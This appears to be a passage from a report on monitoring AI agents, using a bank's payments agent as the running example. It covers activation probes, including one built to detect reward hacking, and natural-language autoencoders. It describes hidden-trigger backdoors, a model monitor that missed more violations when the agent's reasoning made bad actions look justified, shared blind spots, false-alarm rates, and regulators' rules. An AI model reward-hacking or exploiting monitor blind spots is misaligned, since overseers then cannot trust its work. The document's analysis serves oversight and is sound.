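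The tests on ordinary behavior help explain that caution. Most of the claims they checked in NLA descriptions were false, and almost none stated what had caused a behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise two further concerns. The NLA is itself a language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A model may also have information that it can't put into words. In their example, a model with a hidden trigger for some behavior might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

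Another problem is that NLAs take a lot of computation to run and train. An NLA would use about 500,000 tokens to read a 1,000-token response in full. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Linear probes take much less computation, because each reading needs little more than one multiplication and one addition per number in the activation. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found a signal in the activations that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire built linear probes to detect this signal in real time.

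A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, while an NLA's output might include something unexpected. The bank could run a probe on every payment and use the NLA only on those the probe flags. This would lower the cost, but the bank would never run the NLA on a bad payment that the probe missed.

More information doesn't always make a monitor better. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it saw only a record of the agent's actions, but 51 percent when it also saw the agent's full written reasoning. A plausible reason is that the reasoning made bad actions look justified, much as Theta's fluent explanations made people accept more wrong answers. But OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the monitor missed more violations or state how many records the comparison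 covered. In other studies, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

The institute also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute believes this made its evaluation less effective.

### Why most alarms would be false

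Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose the bank's agent proposes 100,000 payments, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. A monitor catches 95 percent of the bad payments and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct ones. It then flags 95 of the 100 bad payments, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 correct ones. The share of alarms that are real is

d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)] = 95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9 percent

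Here d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the share of payments that are bad. An employee would find about one bad payment in every 54 alarms.

The monitor is still useful because it reduces the number of payments to examine from 100,000 to 5,090 and raises the share that are bad from 0.1 to 1.9 percent. But with a share that low, an alarm alone is a poor reason to reject a payment.

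The table shows how the result changes with other monitors:

| Monitor | Bad payments flagged | Correct payments flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Two monitors like the first, and both must flag | 90 | 250 | 27% |

The last row assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes. If they make the same ones, the second monitor changes nothing, so the warning about similar blind spots applies to the bank too. A probe and an NLA that read the same activations might both react to urgent language, while a comparison with the supplier's record would probably fail in different cases.

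The false alarm rate has to be acceptable per payment, not just per token. A monitor that reads 1,000 tokens per payment and wrongly flags one token in 10,000, with independent errors, will flag almost 10 percent of correct payments.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the most helpful approval screen rejected 75.8 percent of unsafe requests and 14.2 percent of safe ones. At those rates, employees who reviewed all 5,090 alarms would stop 72 bad payments and hold up about 709 correct ones. The reviews would take about 47 hours at the experiment's median of 33 seconds per request. Employees would probably do worse, because unsafe requests were far more common in the experiment than among these alarms.

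The bank can estimate the false alarm rate fairly easily because it has plenty of correct payments. If a monitor flags none of 3,000 correct payments, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. The detection rate is harder to estimate because the bank needs many bad payments to test the monitor on, including kinds of fraud it has not seen before.

### What bank regulators ask for

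In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the models that banks use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound when its theory is hard to evaluate. It also covers comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model over time. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to determine the right controls for these systems through their own risk management.

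The guidance doesn't bind banks even where it applies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of the three regulators, supervises national banks. Its bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The bulletin also announces a request for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

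The law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) notes that the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing people who spoke to Reuters, reports that by October regulators were asking banks more practical questions about how they approve and monitor agents' actions, whether they can track and audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down.

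In November, the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI in payments, credit decisions and other areas. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what the agency used to call artificial intelligence. It ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could cause. A simple agent with permission to start transactions may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

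The framework creates no new requirements, but it indicates what examiners may look for. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), another law firm's summary, includes "the ability to explain or trace outputs" among the factors in assessing risk. A log could trace the payment by showing that the payments agent read the invoice and the email, never opened the supplier's record and then wrote the transfer. It would not explain why the agent skipped the record. If examiners accept either a trace or an explanation, a bank could satisfy them without attention maps, token attribution or activation readings.

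The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also focuses on records, advising banks to keep enough of them to reconstruct significant AI actions. These records would help an investigator after a bad transfer, but they would help the employee beforehand only if the approval screen shows the relevant ones while the payment is still on hold.

According to Greenberg Traurig, the framework distinguishes human review before an action from active monitoring by someone who can step in. A reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject, change or stop the action, and a high volume of approvals can undermine the review. By that standard, an employee who faces thousands of mostly false alarms provides little oversight, even if each alarm comes with a good explanation.

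Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may be insufficient for systems that give varying outputs or change with new prompts and vendor updates. The same applies to explanation tools, since a probe trained on one version's activations may become less accurate after an update. A bank that uses a vendor's model remains responsible for the risks of using it, even when the vendor won't provide the activations that the probe needs.

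### Medicine and defense

US medical-device law comes closer to requiring reasons that a person can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to doctors doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A doctor could do this if the software cited the patient's test results and the relevant treatment guideline, but a heatmap of the words that influenced the software would not be enough, because it gives no medical grounds. The exemption also doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, so adding a heatmap to software that reads brain scans would not exempt it from device regulation.

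Military rules put more weight on control. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and activate or deactivate the system's functions through clear procedures. A display could meet those interface requirements by showing the selected target and how to call off the attack, without showing what in the sensor data led the system to select that target.
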